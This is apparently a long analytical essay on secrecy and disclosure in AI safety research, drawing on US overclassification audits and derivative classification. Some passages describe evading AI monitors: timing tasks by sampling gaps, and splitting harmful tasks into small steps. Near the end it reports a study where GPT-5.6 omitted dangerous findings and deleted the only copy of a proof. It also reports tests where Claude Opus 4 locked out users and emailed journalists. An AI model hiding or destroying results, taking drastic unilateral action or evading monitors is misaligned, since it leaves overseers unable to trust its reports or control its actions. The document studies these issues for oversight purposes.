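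The proportion of reviewed changes is an especially good choice, because an attacker learns little from a single number, while outsiders could tell from a falling one that human oversight is shrinking. But Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may not be able to verify such reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can later be used against them. That may be too generous, because a false statement about internal use might never be discovered. They point to a stronger check from 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

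Risk models, which trace the steps from an AI ability to real-world harm and estimate how likely each step is, need to be sorted differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build and share such models. Participants favoured sharing general insights broadly and keeping detailed scenarios and estimates for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

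In a model of a cyberattack, for instance, the structure might be that an attacker must find a flaw, write code to exploit it and avoid detection. Outside experts could notice a missing step from the structure alone. The numbers would show how much AI improves the odds at each step, which would help an attacker decide where to use it. But a regulator needs the numbers to decide whether the total risk is acceptable, so it makes sense that some participants wanted access to depend on the recipient's legal mandate and security clearance.

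Workshop participants also raised the problem that a developer may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation if it reveals a danger before it has a remedy, even if it tells only the right people. No list of tiers can solve this problem. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect those who disclose a risk in good faith. Without such protection, a developer may prefer not to write the risk down at all.

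### Hard cases

The Forum's list covers tests, so it has no obvious place for a training method like the one in the earlier example, which made models follow instructions but also improved them at long tasks. The closest entry is model enhancements, which go to trusted networks that include other AI developers. Sharing with those developers makes sense when the danger is terrorism, because a rival company is unlikely to build a weapon, but it adds to the danger when the concern is that rivals will build stronger models sooner.

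Charnock and colleagues would lean towards publishing such a method. They distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Publishing a description of an alignment practice is safer because it generally doesn't expose a specific weakness. But this argument covers only the risk that someone could use the information to get past a defence, not the risk of speeding up competitors.

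Restricting what rivals may do with the method probably wouldn't help much. The Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information for safety-specific model development, but a single training run could make a model both safer and more capable, and the company that shared the method could not easily tell which improvement its rival wanted. The developer needs to share the method with evaluators and officials but not with competitors. It could use the Forum's private tier, which can admit evaluators and government agencies that need the information for a decision. But the Forum lists only vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets in that tier, so it would have to add safety methods that also improve capability.

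A more common problem is that developers publish a reassuring result but keep the method secret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or make plans, or to give broad summaries or precise technical answers. Under the Forum's scheme, a developer could publish the score on such a test and keep the full set of questions private.

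Details of the method can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nobody hid anything, since OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended version only afterwards. But a reader told only that o3 had not improved on o1 at virology would have been wrongly reassured.

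McCaslin and colleagues sensibly propose that the developer leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body. The developer should also publish a sample question with the dangerous words removed, which still shows readers how difficult the task is. The statement would add very little if it only confirmed that the institute received the files. It is most useful if it addresses what readers can't check, such as whether the questions match the threat and whether the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities.

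Outlines of safeguards have a related weakness, which is that the same outline can describe a good system or a bad one. For example, a company might say that automated monitors check its models' actions and that staff investigate alerts, however well the system works. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A public outline of those systems could have been the same before and after he found them.

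A monitor's design should stay secret, but a developer can often publish how well the monitor works. The developer could report how many times testers tried to get past it and how many attempts succeeded. If testers succeeded alarmingly often, the developer has a good reason to repair the monitor before publishing the figures, but not to leave them out of its reports.

### Results before and after safeguards

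Developers can assess safeguards against misuse more systematically by testing a version of the model that never refuses a request, then the version the public will use, with its refusals and filters. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argue for reporting both sets of results. Each combination of results leads to a different decision.

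| | The safeguarded model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability without safeguards | Release is probably safe, even as a download | Release may be safe, but safeguards must improve before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Access through the company's own servers may be safe, but a download is not | The company must strengthen the safeguards before any release |

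They illustrated this with four models from 2024. They measured ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a separate model judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on ability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored 45% on ability.

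Someone who saw only the ability scores would therefore have judged o1 and GPT-4o equally risky, and someone who saw only the refusals would have judged o1 and Gemini equally risky. The numbers are rough because the researchers used only 39 requests and had no access to versions of the models without safeguards. They warn against treating the results as definitive.

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should know both whether a model can help build a weapon and whether it refuses to, even if one result is reassuring. When a model is too weak to help, testing its refusals still shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a stronger one. If a model always refuses, knowing its hidden ability helps everyone prepare for a jailbreak or a theft of the model. Testers also can't try every attack, so a model that refused every request in a test may still comply when someone invents a new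 trick.

Reporting both results also has risks. The developer may have to build a version that refuses nothing, which thieves would want to steal. If the developer reported that a model was dangerous and poorly protected, attackers would also learn which model to use. Bowen and colleagues therefore accept, as a minimum, that companies publicly say only whether a model crossed each threshold and give the full methods and results to government institutes, which write a public summary.

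The Frontier Model Forum already lists general risk levels before and after safeguards among the findings to publish, but with an asterisk. Developers should drop that qualification and commit to publishing both levels before testing begins. Otherwise, if a company that normally reports both gives only the level after safeguards, readers can roughly infer the missing one.

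## Overclassification and the incentives behind it

A list of tiers only helps if people put material in the right tier, and American investigators have complained since the 1950s that officials choose too much secrecy. Overclassification means withholding information when its release would not do enough harm to justify the secrecy, or classifying it at too high a level. People often confuse both mistakes with faulty markings, which can appear on a document that should be secret.

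Goitein gives many examples of classified information that needed no protection. After an American diplomat attended a wedding in Dagestan in 2006, the embassy gave a Confidential marking to a paragraph on what the two families do on each of the three days. A Navy report on shark attacks stayed classified until 1958, although it included an article from a 1916 museum magazine.

If an official marks a Secret document Top Secret, colleagues who need it may lose access, but the public loses nothing because it couldn't have read the document anyway. A faulty marking, such as a missing name or date, doesn't hide any information by itself, but it makes the classification harder to challenge or end.

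Goitein also counts as overclassification information that stays classified after it is no longer sensitive, which is mostly a failure to review old decisions. Obama's order doesn't define overclassification. ISOO supplied a working definition for *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013), a review by the Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog. Under that definition, information is overclassified if it is classified but fails one of the order's conditions for classification. Those conditions don't include the choice of level, so a document that should be Secret but is marked Top Secret apparently wouldn't count.

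### Officials' estimates

The best-known estimates of overclassification are guesses by people who worked with secrets. Blanton (2005), director of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, listed several for a House subcommittee. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, had said in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified, and William Leonard, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), put the share higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Goitein also cites a 1970 Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick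 Seitz, which concluded that the government could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90%.

These people knew the system well, and Haave and Leonard were criticising a system they helped to run, so the group's agreement that the problem is large is some evidence that it is. The percentages are much weaker evidence, because they are impressions and they cover different things. Haave's estimate of half included information classified one level too high, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Kean was describing only what he had read, and Seitz's task force was concerned with science and technology.

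McDaniel's figure circulates in two versions. In the other one, which Goitein also quotes, 90% of classification protects "bureaucratic turf". The two versions mean different things, because a secret can protect both an agency's turf and the country.

### What auditors found

Auditors who read actual documents have mostly found lower rates. A 2010 law required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to look for misclassification. *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts Under the Evaluation of the Implementation* (2019), published by the inspectors' joint council, CIGIE, includes results from 13 agencies. The table combines some of these results with those from GAO's earlier review.

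| Whose documents | Number reviewed | Wrong or doubtful decisions about secrecy | Faulty markings or other discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2006 | 111 | 26% | 84% |
| Defense Department, 2013 | 220 | About 10% | 70% |
| State Department, 2013 | 34 | 1 document | Not stated |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | None | 16 documents |
| Energy Department, 2016 | 232 | At most 17 documents | 153 documents |
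| Two parts of the Transportation Department, 2016 | Not stated | About 3.5% and 7.5% | Not stated |

The Defense Department's 70% therefore mostly reflects paperwork errors. In just over half of the documents, the inspectors found problems with the block of text that records who classified the information. Only 23 documents were misclassified or overclassified. The Department of Energy (2014) reported errors in 65% of an earlier sample of 231 documents and emails, but that figure combines wrong classification levels with missing sources and wrong dates, so it doesn't measure how much was needlessly secret.

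Software caused some of the mistakes. At one nuclear weapons site, the email system marked every message Secret. Pentagon inspectors found a template that came marked Secret, although its entire content amounted to "nothing significant to report".

GAO's 26% is the share of documents whose classification its auditors questioned. The responsible offices replied about 17 of these 29 documents. In 13 of the 17, GAO had doubted that all of the information marked as classified needed to be classified. The offices agreed that five contained nothing secret and that another was classified one level too high, and they gave no opinion on three. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, nevertheless reported that GAO had found 26% of the documents "misclassified".

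The same group notes that the Energy Department's own reviewers found only 20 misclassified documents among 12,000 between 2000 and 2005. The department had extensive guides and frequent inspections, which may have kept mistakes rare. But GAO found that the department's procedures for choosing which documents to review were inconsistent and lacked transparency, so the sample may have understated the error rate.

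The Federation of American Scientists complained in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that the inspectors had studied how officials classify information but neglected what they classify and why. This is largely fair, and it helps explain why audits find less overclassification than insiders do. An inspector applying the order's conditions will pass a document if an official can describe some plausible damage, whereas Kean was asking whether the information should have been secret at all.

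The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) is a better test of whether the content of records justified secrecy. Since 1995, agencies had removed at least 25,315 records from public access at the National Archives, mainly because they believed the records had been released by mistake. The auditors checked a sample of 1,353 against the standards for continued secrecy. They judged 64% of the withdrawals appropriate, 24% clearly inappropriate and 12% questionable.

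The 24% includes all 134 records that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had reclassified. The auditors called these inappropriate because the rules at the time forbade reclassification, even if the contents were sensitive. Without them, the share falls to about 15%. The rate also varied between groups of records, from zero at the Kennedy Presidential Library to 32% in one group withdrawn by the CIA. The Air Force withdrew most of the records and had a rate of 8%, but its records made up less than a third of the sample. Weighting each group by the number of records withdrawn gives roughly 12% clearly inappropriate and 17% questionable.

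The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* treated the audit as representative of classification throughout the government. But the audit covered old records that one reviewer had released and another had then picked out as sensitive. Needless secrecy is probably more common among old records than new ones, but probably less common among records picked out as sensitive, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

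### Why nobody knows the true rate

None of these figures comes from a random sample of all American secrets. GAO didn't attempt one even for the Defense Department, because a random sample needs a list to draw from and nobody knows how many classified documents the department holds. The other auditors examined particular agencies, offices or collections. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Compliance Follow-up Review of the Department of State's Implementation of Executive Order* (2016) reports that the documents chosen for the department's 2014 self-inspection included nothing marked Top Secret, partly because the official who chose them had no access to the computer system that held such material.

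The inspectors also distrusted the department's official count of 210,846 classification decisions that year. About three-quarters of the total was an unchecked estimate of classified emails from one system, and the rest came from a single archive. Staff hadn't asked other bureaus for figures and had left out the Secretary of State's office. In an earlier year, the department had overstated its count by up to 2.4 million.

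Other agencies had similar trouble. GAO found that the NSA's reported total fell from 12.5 million decisions in 2002 to seven in 2003 because the agency had stopped counting emails. William Cira, then ISOO's acting director, defended the counts in comments published by the Federation of American Scientists, saying that an actual count "is not feasible" and that agencies had at least applied the same method consistently. But GAO had found large differences in method within the Defense Department alone, and inspectors at ten of the 13 agencies found faults in the counts in 2013, according to CIGIE.

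The evidence shows that a secrecy marking doesn't prove that information is dangerous, and that some agencies make far more classification mistakes than others. It isn't good enough to support a single error rate for the whole government.

### Why officials withhold too much

Suppose an official thinks that releasing a report has a 1% chance of doing the country 100 units of harm, and that the public would gain five units of benefit from reading it. The expected harm is one unit, so the official should release the report. But the official may lose their career if the harm occurs and will probably get no credit if the report proves useful, so they have a personal incentive to keep it classified.

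In 1956 a Defense Department committee wrote that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information, but rarely for protecting too much. Almost fifty years later, the commission on the September 11 attacks observed that nobody has to bear the long-term consequences of overclassification.

The written penalties for overclassification have become stricter. President Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse, President Carter's added suspension and removal for deliberate overclassification, and President Obama's also covers negligence. Yet Goitein found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the power to classify for overclassifying. In the 2013 and 2016 reviews, none of the 13 inspectors general reported that an agency had rewarded accurate classification or punished a bad decision.

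Agencies also have no regular way of catching people who overclassify. In 1994 a government commission proposed that each agency appoint an ombudsman to check samples of its secrets and identify who had classified them wrongly, but the government never carried this out.

Classifying a document is also easier than leaving it unclassified, which requires checking it for sensitive details first. Former staff in the Secretary of Defense's office admitted that they classified almost everything they wrote before a decision. When the DoD Inspector General asked people who do derivative classification whether they had seen similar information marked at different levels, more than 60% said they had. Most of them had chosen the higher level for their own documents, to be safe.

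Officials can also use secrecy to win or avoid arguments. A former CIA officer described moving an operation into a restricted channel when a colleague began to criticise it, so the colleague could no longer see it. Others used secrecy to get attention. A retired intelligence official recalled that papers without a classified marking went to the bottom of the pile.

Some officials have used secrecy to hide wrongdoing or mistakes. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on humans if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. It is unclear how common this is. Erwin Griswold, who had argued in court for suppressing the Pentagon Papers, a collection of secret documents on Vietnam, later wrote that classifiers were mainly concerned about embarrassment. The Defense Department's inspectors, by contrast,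 did not believe that any of the overclassification they found concealed lawbreaking, error or embarrassment.

Griswold and the inspectors may both be right, because he dealt with papers the government fought to keep secret, while they reviewed ordinary files. If most needless secrecy comes from caution and habit, forbidding classification for bad motives, as Obama's order does, will prevent only a small part of it.

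### The case for erring towards secrecy

Officials can release a harmless document later if they wrongly withhold it, but they can't take back a secret once it is published. A document that looks harmless may also become dangerous when an adversary combines it with others. Goitein, a strong critic of overclassification, accepts that a wrong release can lead to deaths.

Agencies sometimes release records that should stay secret. Most of the withdrawn records in the National Archives audit met the standard for secrecy, although the public had been able to read them. Some revealed sensitive ways of collecting intelligence, which earlier reviewers, including the Air Force's own, had failed to recognise. Auditors can also wrongly judge that information doesn't need to be secret. Parts of a scientific report seemed overclassified to inspectors at the Environmental Protection Agency until the agency's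 security office explained the threat to their satisfaction.

A bad release can do much more harm than a needless secret, so a sensible official will withhold some documents that turn out to be harmless. If a damaging release is 20 times as bad as a needless secret, the official should withhold any document with more than about a 5% chance of doing damage. Most documents just above that line will prove harmless, but withholding them is still right. Finding that many secrets were harmless therefore doesn't prove that officials were too cautious.

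The damage from releasing a document may be irreversible, which is a good argument for holding doubtful documents for a while. But it is a poor excuse for not checking whether a document contains anything sensitive, and it can't justify classifying an account of wedding customs. The damage from withholding may also be irreversible. The September 11 commission found that excessive secrecy made it harder for agencies to piece together what they knew before the attacks. Goitein adds that officials who see trivial information marked as secret lose respect for the system and take less care with real secrets.

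The CIA withdrew unclassified documents along with classified ones from one State Department collection to obscure which information it was protecting. A developer that withholds details only when the news is bad has the same problem, because readers can infer bad news from the gaps. But the CIA's approach seriously delayed access to harmless records. Archives staff assumed that everything the agency had withdrawn was classified, and some requests for the unclassified documents had been pending for up to four years.

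### Which incentives carry over to AI developers

A researcher at an AI developer probably faces a similar imbalance. Colleagues can see the damage if a published paper helps someone defeat a safeguard or a rival catch up, and they know who wrote it, but when a paper stays inside the company, the outsiders who could have used it never find out what they missed. This is an inference from the researcher's position, not a finding about how developers treat their staff.

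Competition gives an AI developer another reason to keep research secret. The developer can also overclassify without anyone deciding to, because its research stays private until someone writes it up and gets approval to publish it.

Developers also have reason to fear embarrassment. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 disclosed that, when tests presented the model with serious wrongdoing by its users, it could lock them out of systems or send mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic described this as concerning, but hostile news coverage followed, and some readers thought the company wanted the model to behave this way. A rival with a similar finding could have avoided the trouble by not publishing it.

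Other incentives favour openness, and they are stronger at AI developers than in government. Researchers build careers on their publications, and a developer can use good safety research to attract staff and reassure customers. An intelligence analyst gains little from declassifying a report. But developers and their researchers probably gain more from publishing successful methods than failures, so a company could publish a lot of safety research and still withhold the results that outsiders most need.

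### The evidence on unpublished safety research

Research may stay unpublished because nobody had time to write it up, because the developer had a good reason to withhold it, or because the developer withheld it needlessly. Only the last is overclassification, and the available evidence rarely distinguishes it from the other two.

The most specific account is from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Withholding an unflattering safety comparison would be close to what Obama's order forbids. But this account relies on former employees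 and doesn't show how many safety papers the rules delayed or stopped.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. His account suggests that there is a large amount of unseen research, but not that OpenAI should have released it.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal and comes from an outside researcher's informal conversations with a few unnamed current and former employees. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had become more difficult over several years, and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group that has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

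Two Anthropic employees gave a more favourable account. In late 2023 one said the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. In 2025 the other said researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of preparing it.

A handful of people can't represent companies with thousands of employees, and those who still work there have a reason to defend their employer. The researcher who spoke to them suspected that most of the work went unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or results too minor to write up. The accounts are all more than a year old, so the companies may have changed their practices since.

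The self-driving car industry provides evidence that companies may withhold safety knowledge for commercial reasons. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues investigated why these companies rarely share crash data, and concluded that one reason is that the companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A record of an unusual crash can help a company improve its cars, and sharing it would help rivals improve theirs. An AI developer's record of how a safeguard failed could be valuable for the same reason.

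The comparison with the car industry is imperfect. Passengers care directly about whether a car will crash, and companies must show that their cars are safe before they can operate them widely. An AI developer's customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone, so knowledge of how to prevent one may bring less commercial advantage. Research that makes a model more reliable in everyday use is closer to the car industry's crash data, because customers will pay for the improvement.

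No known study has measured how often AI developers overclassify their research. To measure this, a reviewer would need a complete list of a developer's unpublished studies and enough expertise to judge what harm each would do if released. A developer has far less material than the Defense Department, so it could probably compile such a list much more easily. If the reviewer read 100 studies chosen at random from the list and found that the developer had withheld 20 needlessly, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

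## How one secrecy decision spreads through derivative classification

When an official needlessly classifies a fact, derivative classification requires colleagues who reuse the fact to keep the marking, so the mistake may spread to thousands of documents. In the earlier example, a budget analyst took the marking for the generator flaw from a classification guide. Anyone who quoted the analyst's request would have to copy the marking, and so would anyone who quoted the resulting document.

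Working from a guide is better than working from another document. A guide entry names the fact that needs protection, so a writer who leaves out the fact can leave out the marking too. Someone working from a badly marked briefing may see only the word "Secret" at the top and not know which sentence required it. Mistakes are also easier to fix in a guide, because an official can correct the entry once for all future writers but can't easily find everyone who copied the old marking from a briefing.

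Derivative classification only works if the guide is precise. If an entry covers "details of the network", a cautious writer will mark everything about the network. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) describes a review in which the CIA decided that its guide "required greater detail" to help people do derivative classification. In the same review, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut from 95 to 15 the number of decisions barring foreigners from seeing information, and the Army eliminated 77 of its 486 guides. The Federation doubted that such changes alone would lead to new public disclosures. The National Coalition for History (2009) reports that 67% of the guides in use in the 2008 fiscal year had gone more than five years without an update.

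### The official counts

Until the 2017 fiscal year, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published yearly totals of original and derivative classification decisions. The figures below come from ISOO's *2009 Report to the President* and *2010 Report to the President*, and from summaries of other years by the National Archives (2014) and the National Coalition for History. The 2016 totals come from a later National Archives summary, and the rounded 2017 totals come from Goitein.

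| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 203,541 | 23,217,557 | 114 |
| 2009 | 183,224 | 54,651,765 | 298 |
| 2010 | 224,734 | 76,571,211 | 341 |
| 2013 | 58,794 | 80,124,389 | 1,363 |
| 2015 | 53,425 | 52,778,354 | 988 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 1,407 |
| 2017 | Over 50,000 | Nearly 50 million | Under 1,000 |

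Published counts of derivative classification decisions are misleadingly precise. The count more than doubled in 2009 because the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had told agencies to include classified material in every medium, including electronic documents. The National Archives warned that the jump did not reflect an increase in activity. ISOO also attributed the 40% rise in 2010 to new reporting rules. In 2016, ISOO's acting director told the Federation of American Scientists that almost no agency had a trained statistician to help with its estimates. ISOO described the reform of its data collection as a multi-year project in the cover letter to its report on the 2018 fiscal year.

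The last column also doesn't show how far a typical secret spreads. Many of the documents written in 2016 repeated secrets from earlier years, and a fact that appears in a thousand emails may count a thousand times. The derivative total measures how much secret material people write, but it is a poor measure of how many different secrets there are.

Still, original and derivative decisions don't rise and fall together. Between 2010 and 2013, original decisions fell by 74% while derivative ones rose by 5%. In 2015, original decisions rose by 14% while derivative ones fell by 32%. Some of this is probably due to bad counting, but one would also expect it if most secret documents repeat old decisions.

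### Fewer classifiers and no less paper

Congress tried for years to reduce the amount of secret paper by reducing the number of people who could classify it. The CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study, recounts that the executive branch cut its authorized classifiers from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971. The study found "little evidence of a corresponding decline in the birth rate of classified paper". (It was itself a classified document, with a note that its declassification date was impossible to determine. The agency released it in 2012.)

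This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody had counted the documents in either year. The study relied on rough estimates, such as 35 million classified documents at the State Department. An oversight committee also claimed small reductions in classification in 1974 and 1975. The study's account of how the CIA worked is more convincing because it explains why the cut would fail.

The CIA had 1,975 authorized classifiers at the end of 1975. Most were busy supervisors who accepted whatever classification their subordinates had chosen. If an officer forgot to put "Secret" on a document, a secretary added it automatically. Some offices used forms with "Secret When Filled In" printed on them, so even time cards and pay slips became secret.

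An analyst who combined several reports had to copy the highest marking among them or spend time negotiating a change with the people who had classified the originals. A secret that made up 1% of a document could make the whole document secret. According to the CIA study, this "inherited classification" probably accounted for most of the agency's misclassified material. Staff who noticed a wrong marking were supposed to tell its author but never did.

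ISOO's later figures allow a better test. In the 2009 fiscal year, the number of authorized classifiers fell by 38%, from 4,109 to 2,557, because the State Department cut its own from 2,560 to 999. Original decisions fell by only 10%, so many of the people who lost the power had probably seldom used it. In 2010, the number of classifiers fell by another 7%, but original decisions rose by 23%. In 2011, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), the number of classifiers barely changed and original decisions fell by 43%.

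Restricting who may classify seems to affect the number of new secrets only weakly, and it does even less to limit the copying of old ones. It may still be worthwhile because a small group is easier to train and hold responsible. But an AI developer that lets only five managers restrict research will gain little if 2,000 employees must copy the managers' labels onto everything they write.

### Harmless facts that are sensitive together

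Officials sometimes classify a document even though no fact in it is secret. They argue that an adversary could combine harmless facts and learn something dangerous, which is known as the compilation or "mosaic" argument. The Defense Department used this argument in court during the Pentagon Papers case. The CIA study accepted it when the arrangement of the facts itself met the criteria for secrecy, but called it "specious" in many other cases, particularly for lists of unclassified items.

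Obama's order similarly lets officials classify a compilation only if it reveals an association or relationship that needs protection and that the separate items don't reveal.

An AI developer could easily meet this test. Suppose its blog explains that an automated monitor reads everything the company's AI agents do, except at very busy times, when it reads only a sample. A status page shows when demand is high, and a help page lists the tasks that agents may do unattended. Each page is harmless on its own, but an attacker who combines them can work out which task to attempt, and when, for the best chance of escaping notice.

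However, the developer can keep two of the three pages public by delaying the status page by a day, because the attacker can then no longer tell when the monitor is sampling. The mosaic argument usually justifies withholding only one piece, and the developer can choose the piece that the public will miss least.

The argument is also weak when every piece is already public and will stay public. Hiding a summary then delays an attacker only by the time needed to collect the pieces, and AI models have made that sort of collecting quick.

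The argument that a fact might be dangerous in combination with others fails as a general defence of secrecy because an official could use it to withhold anything. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody can prove that every group is harmless. The official should at least have to state what an adversary would learn from the combination.

Defenders of the argument can reply that officials don't know what an adversary already has, so they can't always identify the dangerous combination. This difficulty is real, especially for an agency facing a foreign intelligence service that has been at work for years, and it may justify a short delay while a specialist checks. But officials are equally ignorant about how an adversary might use any other fact, so if ignorance were enough to justify withholding a fact, they could never release anything.

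### One finding in four documents

Suppose a developer's security team finds that its monitor sometimes misses a harmful task when an agent splits the task into very small steps. The trick worked in 12 of 200 trials. The team writes a ten-page report, in which only one paragraph explains how to split the task. The developer could give the whole report one classification label or label each paragraph separately.

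| Document | Whole-document labels | Paragraph labels, each with a stated source |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "Restricted", because of one paragraph | The paragraph on the trick is "Restricted" until engineers fix the monitor, and the rest is "Open" |
| Slide deck | It shows only the 6% figure, but the presenter copies "Restricted" from the report | "Open", citing the report's paragraph on results |
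| Chat thread | An engineer quotes the 6% figure, and either the whole thread becomes "Restricted" or the label gets lost | The engineer links to the slide, and readers can see that the figure is "Open" |
| Paper draft | Another team wants the figure, can't tell why it is restricted and leaves it out | The team prints the figure and leaves out the trick |

With whole-document labels, the company hides a useful number it never decided to hide. It may also fail to protect the trick. If the engineer had described the trick in the chat thread and the label had been lost, the one dangerous passage would have been in an unmarked conversation.

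The difference grows with each round of copying. Suppose each restricted document becomes a source for three more, only one of which uses the restricted paragraph. If all three inherit the label, there will be 364 restricted documents after five rounds, including the original. With paragraph labels, only the document that uses the restricted paragraph is restricted, so there will be six.

Recording the source of each restriction matters most when the secrecy should end. Once engineers have fixed the monitor, the company can search for every passage that cites the restricted paragraph and lift all the labels together. Without recorded sources, someone has to reread each document and guess why it was restricted.

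Paragraph labels take more work. The CIA study called them "onerous" but "hardly infeasible", since the Defense Department was already using them, and recommended that the agency start. It predicted that they would make declassification easier and reduce overclassification when people quoted one document in another. Labelling won't be perfect, since the later audits found that American officials still make many marking errors. Nobody will label every message in a chat, so a developer could give each channel a default label and use software that keeps a restricted passage's label attached when someone pastes it into a chat.

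The CIA study also suggested letting analysts reassess some material when they reused it in a finished report. Developers should copy this idea. The presenter who took only the 6% figure knew that the slides didn't contain the trick, and could have decided on the spot that the deck was harmless if the company's rules had allowed it.

### Restrictions on outsiders and between teams

A developer's restrictions can also apply to documents that other people write using its information. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the results. This is close to derivative classification, except that a government writer can consult a guide, whereas METR had to ask the company.

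Companies' publication rules also seem to apply to whole papers. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, so one commercially valuable section could presumably delay the rest of the paper. A company that labelled each paragraph separately could release the safety results first.

Another way to stop a secret from spreading is to let fewer people see it. Intelligence agencies use compartments, which are small groups whose members need specific permission on top of a security clearance. In a follow-up study, the CIA (1977) estimated that up to half of its working hours might involve material in such compartments.

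Compartments reduce copying, but they can keep information from colleagues who need it. The 1976 study mentions an estimate that between 1,500 and 3,000 sensitive reports a year never reached the CIA's central reference service, and most of these were missing from its index. Analysts and operators sometimes lacked information they needed. If an AI developer restricts knowledge of the monitor's flaw to a compartment, the team building the next monitor might repeat it. The company could reduce this risk with an internal index that lists the subject of each restricted finding and a person to ask, without describing the finding.

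### AI agents that leave things out

AI agents can also make secrecy decisions, because they now do some research and report on it themselves. An agent that leaves a finding out of its report has made such a decision without labeling it. Everyone who relies on the report will repeat the omission, and nothing in their documents will show that a finding is missing.

*GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested how four models handle dangerous discoveries. The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and that it had made and verified a discovery no human could find in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. The researchers also told it that the reports often leaked to the military.

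Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers wrote eight main findings for each field, of which five were "dual-use", or usable for good or harm. One was a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The researchers never stated in the prompt that a finding was dangerous, so the model had to infer this.

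GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it both omitted the result and deleted it. In one mathematics episode, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof and reported only the routine results. If the two percentages cover the same episodes, then in roughly another third it omitted the finding but left the file in place, where a person could still have found it.

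The other models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding, and they reported every deletion. That is much better, because a person then knows something is gone and can ask why, although the result itself may be lost.

GPT-5.6's silence is easier to defend than its deletions. A human scientist might also refuse to send a code-breaking method through a channel that leaks to the military. Kezin and colleagues mention the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and filed a secret patent the next year to keep the idea from spreading. But a patent preserves the idea, with a date and an author, and a government can later release it. GPT-5.6 deleted the only copy of the proof, so it could not be declassified later.

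The scenario makes silence unusually attractive. Normally, one of the best arguments for publishing is that somebody else will soon find the same thing, but the prompt rules that out. The model also has no safe channel and nobody to ask for advice, whereas a real developer could provide both. And a model told it has solved a famous problem, alone and with only one message to send, may well suspect a test or treat the story as fiction. The percentages therefore show what GPT-5.6 can do under odd conditions but are a poor guide to how often it would hide a finding at work.

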